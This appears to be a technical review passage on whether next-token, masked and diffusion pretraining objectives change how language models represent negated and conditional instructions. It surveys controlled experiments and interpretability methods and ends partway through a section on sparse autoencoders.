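# Does the Pretraining Objective Shape How a Language Model Represents Instructions and Constraints?

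## What does each pretraining objective ask a model to learn?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in stages. During pretraining, they train the network on a prediction task using a very large body of text. This training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The task needs no human labels because the text itself contains the answers. The pretraining objective is this task written as a loss function, a formula that gives higher values to worse predictions. A shorter stage called instruction tuning often follows, in which the model trains on examples of instructions and good responses.

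Most current models pretrain by predicting the next word. Some instead restore hidden words, where the hidden share is either small and fixed or varies up to the whole text. Others use one part of the network to read a passage with pieces missing and another part to write those pieces. The training task may affect how a model's internal vectors represent the prohibition and the exception in an instruction such as "Do not refund the order unless the manager approves", and how reliably the model then obeys. There is little direct evidence, because few experiments change only the objective. Most studies compare finished models that also differ in data and size, and nearly all research on internal mechanisms has used next-word models.

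### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In the examples below, every word counts as one token.) The network, nearly always a type called a transformer, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model whose smaller version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, so a nine-token instruction produces 108 hidden states.

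Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. In the simplified notation of Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the new vector for token $i$ is a weighted average:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$, and the weight $w_{i,j}$, which the network computes separately for each text, determines how much token $j$ contributes to the output for token $i$. The attention mask can set some of these weights to zero. A causal mask sets $w_{i,j}$ to zero whenever $j > i$, so each token uses only itself and earlier tokens. A fully visible mask sets none of them to zero. With a prefix mask, tokens in the prefix can use the whole prefix, while later tokens use only themselves and earlier tokens.

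In the refund instruction, the hidden state of "refund" under a causal mask can reflect only "Do", "not" and "refund", at every layer. Under a fully visible mask, it can also reflect "unless the manager approves".

### The losses

All the objectives use the same loss for each token the model predicts. Here $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ is a text of $L$ tokens, and $p_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $a$ when $b$ is visible. The loss for one prediction is $-\log p_\theta$ of the true token, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The objectives differ in which tokens the model has to predict and what is visible when it predicts them.

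**Next-token prediction** makes every token a target once, with all the earlier text intact:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The symbol $x_{<i}$ stands for all tokens before position $i$.

**Masked language modelling** starts with damage. The training program draws a random set $M$ of positions, covers those tokens with a mask symbol, and hands the model the damaged text $\tilde{x}$:

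$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over random draws of $M$. In BERT, $M$ contains 15% of the positions. Because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model, Devlin and colleagues replaced only 80% of the chosen tokens with it, replaced 10% with a random token and left 10% unchanged. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage followed another in the source, and this second task could in principle be the cause of anything peculiar about BERT.

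**Masked diffusion** also hides tokens, at a rate that changes from one example to the next. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = -\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{mask}]\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\Big]$$

The program draws the rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides each token independently with probability $t$, which gives the damaged text $x_t$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 where position $i$ holds the mask symbol and 0 elsewhere. As $t$ increases from near 0 to near 1, the task changes from something like filling one gap in a finished text to something like writing from scratch.

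The factor $1/t$ gives every masking rate equal weight. About $tL$ tokens are missing at rate $t$, so without the factor the heavily masked examples would dominate the sum. The factor also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the whole text, which justifies using the model as a generator. Training at a single fixed masking rate gives no such bound. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loss as a weighted average of masked-language-modelling losses, so the objective is closer to BERT's than the name "diffusion" suggests.

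Perhaps the most useful way to understand the diffusion loss is a theorem by Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*. It shows that the loss equals the average loss from predicting the tokens one at a time in a uniformly random order. The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order of prediction varies. Xiao and Zhu (2026) make the same distinction for an older, related method in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*. A nine-word sentence has 362,880 possible prediction orders, and next-token prediction trains on one of them.

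**Encoder-decoder models** have an encoder, which reads the input through a fully visible mask, and a decoder, which writes the output left to right while it consults the encoder's vectors. They commonly train with one of two losses. For the prefix loss, the program cuts the text at a random point $P$, gives the first part to the encoder and asks the decoder for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = -\sum_{i=P+1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

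This is the next-token loss without its first $P$ terms. The new part is how the model processes the prefix. A prefix language model, which is a single-stack model with a prefix mask, can train on the same loss.

For span corruption, the program drops some tokens, usually 15%, and puts one numbered placeholder where each run of dropped tokens stood. Dropping three words from the refund instruction would give the encoder "Do (gap 1) the order unless the (gap 2) approves", and the decoder would have to write "(gap 1) not refund (gap 2) manager (end)". *MT6* (2021), a paper on multilingual encoder-decoder models, treats this as two functions of the original sentence, one that builds the input $u$ and one that builds the output $v$. The loss is then ordinary left-to-right prediction of $v$:

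$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|v|} \log p_\theta(v_j \mid u, v_{<j})$$

*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) shows that these losses are closely related. It describes a corruption by its mean span length $\mu$, the share $r$ of tokens removed and the number $n$ of spans. With $\mu = L$, $r = 1$ and $n = 1$, span corruption removes the entire text, which leaves something very like next-token prediction. With $\mu = L - P$, $r = 1 - P/L$ and a single span at the end, it becomes the prefix loss. For the refund instruction cut after "order", the prefix loss removes one span of four words, a corruption rate of 44%.

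### Loss, mask, architecture and order of generation

People often use "BERT" or "GPT" to mean a whole package of choices. Tay and colleagues call architecture and objective "commonly conflated", and the attention mask and order of generation belong on that list too. The loss determines which predictions count and how much weight each gets. The attention mask determines which tokens each hidden state can draw on. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers, such as one stack or an encoder with a decoder. The order of generation is the sequence in which a trained model chooses its output words, and a developer can sometimes change it without retraining.

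Architecture and pretraining objective can be chosen separately. Raffel and colleagues trained ten combinations of five architectural variants and two losses, including a single causal stack that learned to restore dropped spans. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, also varied architecture and objective separately. Newer studies use the same stack for different losses. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained one transformer on the next-token and diffusion losses at once, and switched between them by changing only the input and the attention mask. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained a separate model on each loss with the same backbone and settings.

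Even in these two careful designs, the mask has to change along with the loss, because next-token prediction with a fully visible mask would be trivial, since the input would contain the answer. A difference between the two kinds of model can therefore be attributed only to the combination of loss and mask. Isolating the effect of the loss requires a comparison in which both models keep a causal mask.

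The order of generation is more flexible in LLaDA, which begins its answer as a row of mask symbols, predicts all of them at once, keeps some predictions and masks the rest again for the next step. Nie and colleagues could mask predictions at random, mask those with the lowest confidence, or fill the answer in blocks from left to right, all with the same parameters. Filling several positions in one step can cause errors because the model samples each of them independently, as Sahoo and colleagues note. Suppose two words are missing from "Do … refund the order … the manager approves". The pair "not" and "unless" makes sense, and so does "now" and "if", but independent sampling can produce "not" with "if", which reverses the rule.

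### One instruction under each objective

The refund instruction also illustrates several terms. Its negation cue, the word that negates, is "not". The scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to, is "refund the order" and does not include the manager's approval. The instruction is a conditional rule, which has the form "if P then A, otherwise B". Here, a refund is allowed if the manager approves and forbidden otherwise, though the sentence leaves open whether approval also makes the refund compulsory. The instruction also places a constraint on the output, a requirement or prohibition that the output must satisfy. An output violates this constraint if it issues a refund that no manager has approved. A specification is the full set of such instructions, for example all those a shop gives its customer-service model.

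When a model has to predict a word such as "refund", it always has access to an earlier "not" under next-token prediction, the prefix loss and span corruption. With the prefix loss, "not" is either in the prefix or in the part of the continuation that the decoder already has. With span corruption, even if the program drops both words, "not" still comes before "refund" in the decoder's output.

Masked language modelling that masks 15% of tokens leaves the word "not" in place 85% of the time. BERT also selects 15% of tokens but leaves a tenth of them unchanged, so "not" stays in place 86.5% of the time.

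Masked diffusion takes a short integral. At rate $t$ the program hides "refund" with probability $t$ and leaves "not" visible with probability $1-t$, and the loss gives this case a weight of $1/t$:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\; t(1-t)\, dt = \int_0^1 (1-t)\, dt = \frac{1}{2}$$

The total weight on predicting "refund" is $\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, t\, dt = 1$, and "not" is visible for half of it. If $k$ cue words must all be visible, the integrand becomes $(1-t)^k$ and the share becomes $1/(k+1)$. The random-order theorem gives the same answer without calculus. In a random order, "not" comes before "refund" half the time, and "refund" comes last among $k+1$ words with probability $1/(k+1)$. These are shares of the weight, and the shares of the loss will differ because predictions with little context tend to have higher loss.

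| Objective | "not" visible when predicting a later word | $k$ earlier cues all visible | A cue after the target visible, such as "unless" when predicting "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | always | always | never |
| Prefix | always | always | never |
| Span corruption, 15% | always | always | 85% |
| Masked, 15% | 85% | $0.85^k$ | 85% |
| Masked diffusion | 50% of weight | $1/(k+1)$ of weight | 50% of weight |

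(The table assumes that the program picks each token independently. With longer spans, neighbouring words go missing together more often.)

With two cues, such as "not" and "unless", the masked model sees both 72% of the time, and the diffusion model sees both for a third of the weight. With three cues, the figures are 61% and a quarter. But the masked model's share for $k$ cues, $0.85^k$, shrinks faster than the diffusion model's, $1/(k+1)$. From 19 words upward, the diffusion model sees them all more often, because it occasionally draws a masking rate close to zero and hides almost nothing. For seeing every word of a fifty-word instruction, the shares are about 2% for the diffusion model and 0.03% for the masked model.

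Shares also don't show how many predictions each objective makes. In one pass over the nine words, next-token training makes seven predictions of a later word with "not" in view. Masked training at a 15% masking rate averages 0.9 such predictions, and diffusion averages about 1.2 before weighting.

These calculations describe only the training signal and are not evidence of what a model learns. A visible word helps lower the loss only if it changes what is likely to come next. The word "order" is about as likely after "Do not refund the" as after "Do now refund the", so ignoring "not" at that point would barely raise a next-token model's loss. Ignoring it would raise the loss more one word later, where "unless" is more likely after the prohibition than after the command. A masked objective can also require the model to recover "not" itself from the words on both sides, whereas a next-token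 model has to predict it from "Do" alone. Experiments are needed to determine which of these tasks teaches a model more about negation.

The arithmetic may also stop applying after pretraining. When Nie and colleagues tuned LLaDA on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, they masked tokens only in the response. A "not" in the prompt was therefore visible for every prediction, as in a next-token model. Diffusion models are commonly, but no longer always, tuned this way. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports tuning the successor model, iLLaDA, with tokens masked in both the prompt and the response, over 12 passes through about 25 billion tokens of instruction data. The one-half figure therefore still applies during iLLaDA's tuning.

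### Information a model holds and information it uses

Researchers commonly use three methods to look inside a model. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property. Researchers might collect hidden states for thousands of words, label each word as inside or outside the scope of a negation, train the probe on these examples, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information can be read out of the hidden states, but not that the model relies on it. For example, a probe might detect "this refund is forbidden" in nearly every hidden state of a model that goes on to issue the refund. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limits of the method.

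*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses the properties that probes detect by deleting a property from the hidden states and measuring whether predictions got worse. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used a property. The effect of deletion also often depended on whether the input contained mask symbols, so a probing result for a BERT-style model on intact text may not hold for the masked text it trained on. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, deleting random directions worsened predictions more than the original tool's targeted deletion did. This undermines the claim that the loss of the targeted property caused the damage. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, passed the same comparison with random deletion.

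Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher could run the model on "Do not refund the order" and save its hidden states, then run it on "Do now refund the order" and replace one hidden state, such as that of "refund" at layer 6, with the saved version. If the output shifts towards withholding the refund, that hidden state was sufficient to restore the prohibition. Copying in the other direction tests whether it was necessary to maintain the prohibition. A hidden state can be sufficient without being necessary, if the model also stores the prohibition in a second place and either is enough, or necessary without being sufficient, if the model needs both.

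A patching result covers only the difference between the two prompts, so the pair above doesn't show how the model handles "unless". The choice of metric and the way of altering the prompt can also lead to quite different conclusions about the same model, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and feeds it directly into the model's output step, which normally receives only the final layer's state. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for each word. Ranking the words by score at each layer shows where the model begins to favour "refund" or "decline". The method requires no trained classifier or second prompt. Like a probe, it shows what information can be read from a hidden state, but not whether later layers use that information.

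Using a lens also needs care when the models being compared had different objectives. In a next-token model, the hidden state at "not" predicts the word after it, while in BERT and LLaDA the hidden state at a position predicts the word at that same position. A lens applied to the same word in both kinds of model would therefore show predictions for different positions. Samuel and Charpentier removed this mismatch in their dual-objective model by having the hidden state at position $i$ predict token $i+1$ under both losses, so their model is unusually convenient for such comparisons.

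## What changes when only the objective is changed?

Comparing two well-known models rarely shows the effect of the pretraining objective, because the models differ in other ways too. The smallest standard versions of BERT and GPT-2, OpenAI's early next-token model, are similar in size. But BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia and had a second training task, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. If BERT handled "unless" better than GPT-2, the cause could be the loss, the attention mask, the second task or the text.

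LLaDA and Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of next-token models, differ more. LLaDA's training data had 2.3 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5's had 18 trillion. The versions researchers usually compare have 32 and 28 layers, respectively, and split text into tokens differently. A comparison like this is confounded, meaning that a difference other than the objective could explain the result.

To isolate the objective's effect, researchers train new models on the same text, with the same architecture and settings, changing only the objective. This is expensive, so the models are small by current standards. The largest in the experiments below have about two billion parameters, and most have under one billion.

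### Replacing masked prediction with stranger tasks

In one of the earlier experiments of this kind, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) changed the loss but kept the attention mask the same. For *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, they trained BERT-style models on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, each with a different task. One model predicted masked words, as usual. Another identified words that had been shuffled or replaced. The other three tasks were meant to teach little about language. In these, the model predicted only the first character of each masked word, the sum of its character codes modulo 5, or a randomly assigned label from 0 to 4.

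Alajrami and Aletras then trained probes to detect nine properties of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, the number of its subject and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They also trained each model further on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The table gives scores for the largest models, including an average over the nine probes calculated from the published results. The "odd word" probe detects whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another, and random guessing scores about 50%.

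| Pretraining task | Nine probes, average | "Odd word" probe | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore masked words | 76.4 | 61.7 | 79.8 |
| Find replaced words | 78.1 | 59.6 | 79.8 |
| First character | 76.4 | 56.5 | 76.7 |
| Character-code sum | 76.1 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| Random label | 67.3 | 50.4 | 56.4 |

(The paper's text credits masked prediction with 83.6% on a probe for sentence structure. Its results table gives that score to the model that found replaced words, and 76.9% to masked prediction.)

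Models trained to predict the sum of a hidden word's character codes, modulo 5, got almost the same average probe score as models trained to predict the word itself. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that data and model size may matter more than the objective. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but the sum still depends on the hidden word. For example, the character codes of "refund" add up to 644, which leaves 4 when divided by 5. To predict that 4 better than chance, a model has to work out which words would fit the gap, so the task is a coarser version of masked word prediction. Only the random label is unrelated to the hidden word, and with that objective the average fell by nine points.

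Some of the probes were also so easy that the objective barely affected the score. In a smaller, eight-layer model, training on random labels gave 86.1% on the tense probe, against 85.9% for masked prediction. The model could learn nothing about tense from random labels, so the probe must have relied on traces of the words themselves. The odd-word probe depends more on context, and in the largest models its scores ranged from 61.7% for restoring words down to chance for random labels. It is the most relevant of the nine probes here, since changing "not" to "now" also matters only in context. But the test swapped only nouns and verbs, so it didn't cover words like "not".

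All five models used a fully visible attention mask, and none was trained to predict the next token. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the loss unusually well, but few developers have to choose between the objectives it compares.

### Paired models trained on the same text

In practice, developers choose between next-token prediction and some form of masked prediction. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built the Ettin suite to compare them. The suite has a pair of models at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained by next-token prediction with a causal mask, and the other by masked prediction with a fully visible mask. The two were otherwise the same, including their training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for the five smaller sizes and a third of that for the largest. Earlier controlled comparisons,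 such as the one behind the small hybrid model GPT-BERT, used far less text.

Weller and colleagues also took the finished models and continued training each on the other objective, for 2.5% as many tokens as in the original training. That gives four training histories at every size. The table shows two results for the three largest sizes. The first is the score on MNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each model trains on examples of this task before the test. The second is the average score on ten tasks that developers normally use to test next-token models, which the models take without further training.

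| Training history | MNLI, 150M | MNLI, 400M | MNLI, 1B | Ten tasks, 150M | Ten tasks, 400M | Ten tasks, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 89.2 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Next-token | 85.6 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 46.2 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| Masked, then next-token | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 43.6 | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Next-token, then masked | 85.8 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 43.7 | 48.4 | 52.5 |

When trained on the same text, masked models scored 1.9 to 3.6 points higher on MNLI than next-token models at every size. The 400-million-parameter masked model beat the 1-billion-parameter next-token model. But on the ten tasks, the next-token model scored 8.3 points higher than the masked model at the largest size.

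About 60% of that 8.3-point lead comes from just two of the ten tasks, the trivia test TriviaQA and the science test SciQ. TriviaQA requires a model to write out its answer. Masked models can only do this through a workaround, in which the program puts three mask symbols at the end of the text, has the model fill the first and repeats. Much of the lead therefore seems to concern writing rather than reading. (In the paper's table of individual tasks, the next-token rows have the columns for SciQ and another test, SIQA, the wrong way round, as a second table of the same scores shows. At 1 billion parameters the next-token model scored 93.8% on SciQ and the masked model 64.5%, so the paper's remark that masked models do better on SciQ is mistaken. The averages are unaffected.)

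The models that switched objectives during training are perhaps the most informative. Those that switched from next-token to masked prediction could then use later tokens, but their MNLI scores hardly changed, going from 89.9% to 89.0% at the largest size. Those that switched from masked to next-token prediction lost access to later tokens but still beat the models trained only on next-token prediction at all six sizes, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. So on MNLI, the first objective's effect persisted after both the loss and the attention mask changed.

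A different result in the same paper is a reason not to generalize from this one. WinoGender gives a model a sentence with two people and a pronoun, and asks whom the pronoun refers to. At 400 million parameters, the masked model was right 70.3% of the time and the next-token model 55.3%, where guessing gets 50%. The advantage did not persist when a model switched from masked to next-token training (54.0%), and switching the other way did not produce it (55.1%). The 15-point gap is of interest here because working out what a pronoun refers to is a little like working out what a negation applies to, in that both connect one word to another part of the sentence, but a model could easily have one skill without the other.

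### The order of objectives, and the length of training

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, ran a similar comparison with more variations and less text. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, typically on 100 billion tokens, and varied the masking rate between 20% and 50%. They then briefly trained each model on twelve tasks, with six learning rates and five random seeds per task.

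Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found masked models ahead on MNLI, but by much more than in Ettin. With 40% masking, the gap was 7.1 points at 610 million parameters and 12.5 points at 1 billion. One likely reason is that they tested every model on the twelve tasks with a fully visible attention mask, which the next-token models had never used, and gave it at most 32,000 examples of each task. The scores therefore reflect in part how fast a model adapts to a new mask.

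Two of the results look like failures to adapt. The larger next-token model did worse on MNLI than the medium one (71.9% against 75.5%). On ReCoRD, where a model has to fill a gap with a name from a passage, the medium next-token model scored 0.4% and the masked model 39.9%. That gap seems too large to reflect only how much information each model had about the passages, especially since the next-token model was slightly better at recognizing names of people and places (92.7% against 92.2%).

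Further training with masked prediction mostly closed the gap. The table shows the medium model's scores on MNLI and on SQuAD-v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. A model that always declines to answer gets about 50% on SQuAD-v2, and the pure next-token model scored barely higher. Every row has the same total of 42,000 training steps.

| Next-token steps, then masked steps | MNLI | SQuAD-v2 |
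|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| 10,000, then 32,000 | 83.8 | 72.3 |
| 21,000, then 21,000 | 83.3 | 67.8 |
| 32,000, then 10,000 | 81.9 | 64.5 |
| 42,000, then none | 75.5 | 56.4 |

Training first on next-token prediction and then on masked prediction worked better here than masked prediction alone, as long as the first stage was short. This seems to contradict Ettin, where a next-token model that switched to masked prediction never caught up on MNLI with a model trained only on masked prediction. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training text. A model learns from every token in next-token prediction but only from the hidden tokens in masked prediction, which matters most when text is scarce.

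The length of the second stage relative to the first may also matter. In another experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a fully trained next-token model 22,000 further steps of masked prediction. Its MNLI score rose from 75.5% to 84.0%, slightly above the 83.3% of a masked model with the same extra training. Those steps covered about 52 billion tokens, half as many as the original training. Most of the Ettin models received a similar 50 billion tokens after switching objectives, but that was only a fortieth of their original training. A long enough second stage can probably remove the effects of the first objective, though nobody has varied its length within Ettin.

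The result can also depend on when the models are compared. After 2,000 steps, the next-token model led on MNLI by 60.5% to 49.4%, but by 10,000 steps the masked model led by 73.4% to 69.8%. Researchers who stop an experiment early may therefore conclude that an objective is better when it only makes the model learn faster.

### Next-token prediction against masked diffusion

Equal training is harder to define for diffusion models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares one next-token model and one masked diffusion model trained on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Both were trained on the same kind of processor for 20,000 steps of equal size, or about six and a half passes through the text. The runs took 108 and 113 minutes.

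The next-token model reached its best loss on unseen stories at step 14,000 and then got worse, a sign that it had begun to memorize its training text. The diffusion model was still improving when training stopped. The shapes of the two loss curves can be compared, but their values (1.59 and 3.41) can't, because the losses measure different things.

Vicentino also generated 1,000 stories with each model. Of the next-token model's stories, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% opened with five words that no other story shared. Of the diffusion model's stories, 93.4% had a unique five-word opening, though they contained occasional grammatical errors. Some of this variety may come from the sampling settings. The diffusion model used a higher initial temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and a repetition penalty, which the description of the next-token sampler does not include.

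Vicentino describes the type of model as the only variable, but the diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters. That difference was avoidable, since Prabhudesai and colleagues used one backbone for both losses. Vicentino also did only one run of each model and did not test understanding. The experiment is useful mainly for its learning curves.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) helps explain those curves. Diffusion models tend to do well when training repeats a small amount of text many times. Gao and colleagues tested whether this comes from the diffusion loss or simply from corrupting the input. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens, repeated 120 times. One was an ordinary next-token model, one was a diffusion model, and one used the causal mask and next-token loss but had input tokens hidden at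 random rates, as in diffusion.

The ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8% on six common-sense and language tasks. The diffusion model and a next-token model trained with some input tokens hidden both averaged about 48%, and their losses on unseen text were nearly identical, so almost all of the diffusion model's advantage came from hiding tokens. Improving on the ordinary model didn't require diffusion or hidden tokens, since a next-token model with dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reached 51.3%.

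This design can also separate the effect of hiding input tokens from the effect of changing the attention mask, which the previous section's table had to treat together. With Gao and colleagues' damaged input, an earlier "not" is visible only half the time when the model predicts "refund", as in masked diffusion, but the model keeps its causal mask and still predicts every next token. Researchers can therefore keep the causal mask and test whether hiding negation cues during training teaches a model to ignore them.

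When text is plentiful, next-token models learn more than diffusion models from the same amount of computation. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure the difference. They trained models of many sizes at each of five compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget. They then estimated how much computation a next-token model would have needed to reach the same loss.

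A masked diffusion model that processes the whole text at once needed 17.8 times as much computation when scored with the usual upper bound. That bound averages over random prediction orders, but diffusion models generate text by making their most confident predictions first. Scoring the same models in that order lowered the figure to 12.8. Diffusion within short blocks of text lowered it further, to between 3.0 and 9.6 depending on the block length and architecture.

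A comparison of how the two kinds of model handle instructions therefore has to hold either computation or loss equal. With equal computation, the diffusion model will usually be the weaker language model, and it might misread "unless" for that reason alone. Matching the models on loss means giving the diffusion model many times more training. Reporting both comparisons would show whether a difference in handling "unless" reflects more than general skill.

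The name "masked diffusion" also covers losses that treat a word like "not" differently. With the $1/t$ weighting in LLaDA's loss, "not" is visible for half of the weight on predicting "refund". Wang and colleagues dropped the factor $1/t$ to make training steadier. The share is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt}{\int_0^1 t\,dt} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Vicentino dropped it too, and drew the masking rate as $\sin^2(\pi t/2)$ with $t$ uniform, which makes very high and very low rates more common. The same calculation gives

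$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sin^2(\pi t/2)] - \mathbb{E}[\sin^4(\pi t/2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sin^2(\pi t/2)]} = \frac{1/2 - 3/8}{1/2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

A result about negation in one diffusion model may not carry over to another, even before anyone considers data or size.

### Similarity between layers

The experiments so far mostly measure what models can do. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) instead examines hidden states in three existing models of similar size. LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start, while Qwen2.5 is a next-token model. Dream-7B is the most useful of the three for telling competing explanations apart, because it began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model.

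Their main measure is the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state at one layer, $h_\ell$, and at the next:

$$\text{sim}(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert\, \lVert h_{\ell+1} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, so the layer changed little except the vector's length. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of its 32 layers and then fell, with the largest changes near the end. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had such a plateau, and Dream's curve closely followed Qwen2.5's.

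Goel and colleagues also compared the hidden states of neighbouring tokens within a layer. In LLaDA's early layers, these were very similar, while in Qwen2.5 and Dream they changed considerably from token to token at all depths. They call this second pattern "recency bias" and take it as a sign that recent tokens dominate. But the similarity of two neighbouring hidden states doesn't show which earlier tokens influenced either one. A hidden state could differ sharply from its neighbour and still carry information about a "not" from the start of the prompt. One could measure recency directly by changing a distant word and a nearby word and seeing which change moves the hidden state more.

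They then removed the layers that changed the hidden states least in each model, never two in a row, by passing the hidden states directly to the next layer. The table gives the share of the original score that remained, averaged over two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Model | 2 layers removed | 4 layers removed | 6 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102% | 93% | 92% |
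| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85% | 43% | 5% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Dream, before instruction tuning | 78% | 65% | 17% |

LLaDA kept nearly all of its ability when six layers were removed, while Qwen2.5 kept almost none. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream partly resistant to layer removal, because Dream held up better than Qwen2.5. However, they compared Dream before instruction tuning with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. When both models are instruction-tuned, Dream does slightly worse than Qwen2.5 with four or six layers removed, so Dream's apparent advantage may have more to do with instruction tuning than with diffusion.

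The paper concludes more broadly that the diffusion objective causes the redundancy in LLaDA's early layers. Dream is good evidence against some rival explanations. LLaDA's early hidden states might look alike simply because most of the answer starts as identical mask symbols, or LLaDA might tolerate losing layers because it can revise its predictions over several steps. Dream's answer also starts as mask symbols, and Dream also writes in several steps and has a fully visible attention mask, yet it behaves like Qwen2.5. These features therefore can't be enough to produce LLaDA's pattern.

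The remaining explanations involve how LLaDA was built or trained, and the objective is only one of them. Dream and Qwen2.5 share an architecture, a tokenizer and a first training run on the same text, while LLaDA shares none of these with them. The three curves would look the same if LLaDA's plateau came from its data or training settings. Goel and colleagues leave fully controlled comparisons to future work.

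Their explanation for Dream is that its initial next-token training had a lasting effect. The Ettin results on MNLI make this plausible. Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and trained it on about 580 billion more, or about 3%. That is close to the 2.5% that did not change the Ettin models. Researchers could test the explanation directly without training new models, because Weller and colleagues have published all of theirs, including the ones that switched objective. Measuring the similarity between layers in those models would show whether a plateau appears when only the loss and mask change. Ettin has no diffusion models, but masked prediction is close enough to diffusion for the result to be informative.

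### Features inside diffusion models

Cosine similarity shows how much a layer changes a hidden state without showing what the change is about. A sparse autoencoder tries to say more. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a long list of numbers $h$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

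The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $h$ is called a feature. Because only a few features are active at once, people can often describe what a feature responds to, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features on the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, and on the next-token models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 for comparison. They replaced one layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the change in the model's own loss. The loss normally rises in next-token models because the reconstruction loses information, but it sometimes fell in the early layers of both diffusion models.

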